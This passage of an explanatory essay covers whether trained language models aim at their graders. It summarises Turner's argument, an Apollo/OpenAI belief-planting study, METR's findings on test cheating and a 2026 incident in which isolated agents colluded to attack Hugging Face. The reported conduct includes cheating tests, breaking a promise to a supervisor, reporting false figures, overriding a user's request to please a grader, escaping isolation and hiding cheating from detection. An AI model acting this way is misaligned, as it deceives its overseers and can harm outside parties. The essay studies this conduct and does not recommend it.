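The number claim therefore matters less here than in AIXI. AIXI weighs a reward now against a reward at any later step, so all its rewards must be on one scale. The group-relative method only compares answers to the same prompt.

### Who receives the reward?

AIXI uses each reward as evidence about its environment and plans its actions to get more reward. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) argues that neither is true of a model in training, which never "sees" the reward. The essay compares the model's situation to acting for a while, falling unconscious, and waking up with no memories and slightly different inclinations.

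Legg and Hutter had modelled the reward channel on animal training. The essay proposes breeding as a better comparison. A breeder who tells a hundred dogs to sit and breeds only from those that do will eventually have dogs that sit on command, without ever giving one a biscuit. The comparison is inexact because a breeder has to wait for useful variation to appear, while the gradient indicates how to change the model. But it does show that a reward can shape behaviour without the learner receiving it.

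Even if the model and the training program are counted as a single agent that receives a reward for every answer, that agent is very different from AIXI. The model, which is the part that can plan, still receives no reward, because the reward goes to the training program, which only follows a fixed rule. Developers can also stop the training program, and the model then goes on answering questions with no reward anywhere in the system. AIXI's formula can't represent this case.

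### Turner's argument

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument about tampering applies to a language model only if training has turned it into an agent that chooses actions for the reward it predicts. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that policy gradient training probably won't produce such an agent.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward to completing the task when it can do only one. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot is processing rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen whatever in it recognises rubbish and picks it up. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, since no update has strengthened a tendency to pursue updates. It even has a reason to avoid the button, because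 pressing it would gradually train the robot to press buttons instead of picking up rubbish.

One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for having descendants, but didn't produce people who care only about that. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that coincides with reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for pursuing reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things.

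Some theorems in reinforcement learning guarantee that an agent ends up with the policy of highest reward, but Turner points out that their conditions don't hold for real agents. The theorems typically require the agent to keep trying every action, and a robot that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself. An agent can also avoid an experience because it foresees how it would be changed, as people do with addictive drugs.

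Turner agrees that AIXI maximises reward, and expects it to kill people and then take control of its reward unless the reward is something like a constant. He writes "always", which is stronger than Cohen's six assumptions support. But he knows of no reason to think that as real training improves, it produces anything closer to AIXI.

Turner acknowledges some limits of his argument. He expects capable agents to care about reward a little, as a secondary value. He also says that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, since reward is what the tasks have in common, and that he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. This last gap turned out to matter, because Turner's robot learns about the button only after it has learned to care about rubbish, while a language model has already learned about rewards, graders and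 unit tests from its pretraining text before the first reward-based update. If it ever chooses an answer because a grader would score it highly, and the grader does, the update can strengthen that way of choosing.

### The case for aiming at the grader

The opposing view is that a capable model will work out how its developers score it and aim for a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that this is mainly because working out what the grader checks helps under almost any reward function, while a habit such as writing good code helps only with coding tasks.

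Suppose a model trains on 1,000 tasks. The grader rewards what the developers want on 950 of them, and on the other 50 it rewards something else, such as passing an inadequate test. A model that always does what the developers want gets a total reward of 950, compared with 1,000 for a model that always does what the grader rewards. On each of those 50 tasks, if one of four answers aims at the grader and the other three are honest attempts that fail, the first gets an advantage of 1.73.

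If the developers then repair all 50 graders, both models earn 1,000. Training no longer favours the model that follows the grader, but it can't favour the other model either, because the two give the same answers. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect reward-seeking to be hard to remove once a model has learned it.

Turner's argument differs from this one mainly in its assumption about what the model is like when the divergent tasks come up, and less in its mathematics. If nothing in the model ever responds to the grader, training cannot strengthen such a response. Experiments are needed to determine how often current models respond to the grader.

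### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model's good behaviour can't show which of them it is following. Asking the model isn't reliable either. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a model that chose to side with users because graders would reward this. Instead of asking the model, they changed what it believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

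They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To change those beliefs, they trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. For example, one copy of the model might read that OpenAI's automatic code grader prefers a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy would read the reverse. The documents described only what the grader and the users liked, because a model that read about other models' behaviour might have copied it.

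The documents had to describe what both the grader and the users wanted. In earlier trials, the researchers changed beliefs about only one party. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership then read that European law favoured compact lists, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote compact lists. If the documents say that the grader and the users disagree, a model can't explain following the grader as a way of serving the users.

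Let $p$ be how often a model uses a feature after reading that the grader likes it and the other party dislikes it, and let $q$ be how often it does so after reading the reverse. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If the model writes compact lists 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, $\Delta$ is $1.39+0.85$, or about 2.2. A model that ignores both parties scores 0, and one that follows the users scores below 0. $\Delta$ uses a logarithm because a feature the model already uses 95% of the time can't become much more common, however strongly the model responds.

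The researchers first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In most cases the method correctly identified which party a version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The unmodified model already leaned that way, and the researchers think the extra training hadn't fully overcome this.

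They then applied the method to four stages of a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, models from late stages followed the grader more than models from early stages, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The increase was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little. If later models had merely absorbed the documents better, the effect of these documents should have grown too.

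### A promise and a grader

Coding style doesn't matter much, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with honesty instead. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | It has read that the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | It has read the reverse |
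|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the rate at which the late model broke its promise before it read any documents. The 9% is more informative. When it was told that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, the late model nearly always kept its promise, so a developer who tested it under those conditions would probably have called it honest. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could succeed only by reporting false figures.

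Cheating in training seems to strengthen the tendency. The original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred way of building lists by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

These results count against the view that training leaves models indifferent to their graders, but they don't show that the models are reward optimisers in Turner's sense. In the promise test, the model that broke its promise also completed its task, so it never had to choose between the task and the reward. The definition of reward-seeking also covers a model that seeks approval for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself. The o3 models were intermediate stages of a production run and had received no safety training, so the percentages may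 not hold for a finished product.

The experiment shows how a reward that a model is never shown can still guide its choices. The late model acted on its beliefs about a grader, and the researchers changed its behaviour by changing those beliefs, without giving it a different reward. Some of this may happen without visible reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

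### Cheating in tests

Models also try to cheat graders when nobody has planted beliefs in them. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. METR defines cheating as any attempt to raise the score by exploiting faults in the test or using strategies the task forbids.

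The amount of cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours.

The model isn't being trained during such a test, so it gets no reward or update for a high score. A reward optimiser that knew this would have nothing to gain by cheating. A model might cheat anyway because training strengthened a habit of making tests pass by whatever means worked, which is the kind of explanation Turner prefers. It might also cheat because it is trying to satisfy whatever grader it thinks is present. We can't tell from the cheating rate alone which explanation is right, and METR believes the wording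 of prompts and tasks also affects the rate.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. This could happen if developers punish only the cheating they detect, because the training updates then make detected cheating less likely and both honest work and hidden cheating more likely.

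### Agents that guessed at their scorer

In a much larger incident in July 2026, agents running OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and a large sample of their reasoning. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

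An unintended fault in the test gave many of the agents impossible tasks, which they could pass only by deceiving the automatic scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack seemed mainly motivated by a wish to understand how the scorer worked, more than to steal the answers.

The agents didn't know how the scorer worked. They believed it would check both whether their answers were right and how they had obtained them, and they put much of their effort into getting past the check on their methods. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check. An agent that saw its rewards could have found this out by submitting an answer, but these agents were shown no reward while they worked.

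This is stronger evidence that models can aim at a grader than the cheating rates are, because the agents discussed the scorer at length and chose their actions accordingly. It fits less well with the idea that each agent maximised its own reward. Some agents risked their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others. The sacrifice was often small, because recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left, and at least one told its recruit that the recruit had no score left to lose. Still, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to volunteer. Wijk and colleagues report that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

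It is hard to say how common such behaviour is, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and the investigators studied only those that used the shared message board. They also relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, and warn that those systems were often unreliable.

Turner was right that nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning makes a trained model want reward, and none of this evidence shows a model that values reward for its own sake. But he concluded in 2022 that there was no strong reason to focus on the possibility that models might want reward. Models that act on their beliefs about a grader, against what their developers want, are a strong reason, because they cause much of the trouble that people feared from reward optimisers, whatever the models ultimately value. A better test of Turner's claim would offer a model a task it could complete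 only by giving up its score, in many different settings, without telling it which to prefer.

### Rewards written into the prompt

Some uses of language models do include the reward in the percept. In-context reinforcement learning gives the model a prompt containing its earlier attempts and the score for each, which serves the same role as AIXI's history. The model then makes another attempt. Its parameters stay the same, so any improvement comes from the prompt.

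Showing a model its rewards restores information about their level. Suppose a shop owner asks for slogans and scores the first four 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. A model shown these scores has evidence that all four slogans were good and that small variations will do. If the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, it should stay close to the first slogan. The group-relative update would treat the two cases alike.

A model that sees its scores can also explore, like the robot that scrubbed once to find out whether scrubbing brought reward. It might use its second attempt for an unusual slogan that will probably score badly, because the result will help with the third. Developers can encourage this by training the model on whole series of attempts and rewarding the total score. The model then has two rewards, one that it reads and one that is used to adjust its parameters, and the two can differ. If the reward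 used to adjust the parameters counts only the final attempt, low scores on earlier attempts do not reduce it.

Even so, the score in the prompt differs from AIXI's reward. AIXI's formula adds up the rewards, so AIXI can only pursue them. A language model reads a score as text, and what it does with the score depends on its training and instructions. If the owner explains that low scores are better, the model can aim for low ones. The prompt also doesn't reliably mark which number is the reward. If the model opens a web page that contains the words "score: 1.0", it has to work out that this score didn't come from the owner.

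A reward in the prompt can also conflict with what the user asks for. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late o3 model for an odd number, while technical information in the prompt showed that a grader would reward even ones. The model disregarded the user's request in order to satisfy the grader. The researchers picked this example for its clarity, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

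### Learning from measured consequences

A more ambitious way to bring rewards back is to let agents learn continually from the consequences of their actions. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, contrast this with the current "era of human data", in which models learn from text people wrote and from examples and preferences experts supply. They predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman abilities by learning mostly from experience.

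Sutton is the author of the reward hypothesis, and Silver, his former doctoral student, led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind. Sutton argued in 2019 that the biggest advances in AI come from machines that improve themselves with a lot of computing power and little built-in knowledge, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. The new proposal's central idea is the grounded reward, a signal that depends on what actually happened, according to *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post that largely agrees with the proposal. Such a reward could come from an experiment's measurement, the result of running a program or the effect of a treatment.

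Grounded rewards address a weakness of human ratings, which people often give before they know the consequences. Suppose an assistant advises someone on how to sleep better. She may give the advice a thumbs-up that evening because it sounds kind, whereas a wristband that records her sleep provides a reward the next morning, however the advice sounded. With such rewards, the assistant could also keep learning after its release, which a model with fixed parameters and no rewards can't do.

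Grounded rewards can be slow and hard to trace to a cause. If the woman sleeps an hour longer, the reason may be the assistant's advice, a quiet street or a tiring day. A single number also can't explain what went wrong. *Experience Is More Than Reward* argues that experience is broader than reward, and that an account built mainly on reinforcement learning leaves out how people learn from each other through language. If the woman tells the assistant that its breathing exercise kept her awake, it learns more than it could from the wristband's reading of five hours. An agent that receives a grounded reward can also read what people write.

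A reward based on a measured consequence still depends on the instrument that measures it. The wristband may record the wearer as asleep when she is only lying still, so advice to lie still would earn as much reward as advice that helped her sleep. A model trained on hidden ratings has to guess what its grader checks, but an assistant that can read the wristband's data sees the number that determines its reward, or something very close to it, every morning. It can then find out by experiment which advice raises the reading without improving her sleep.
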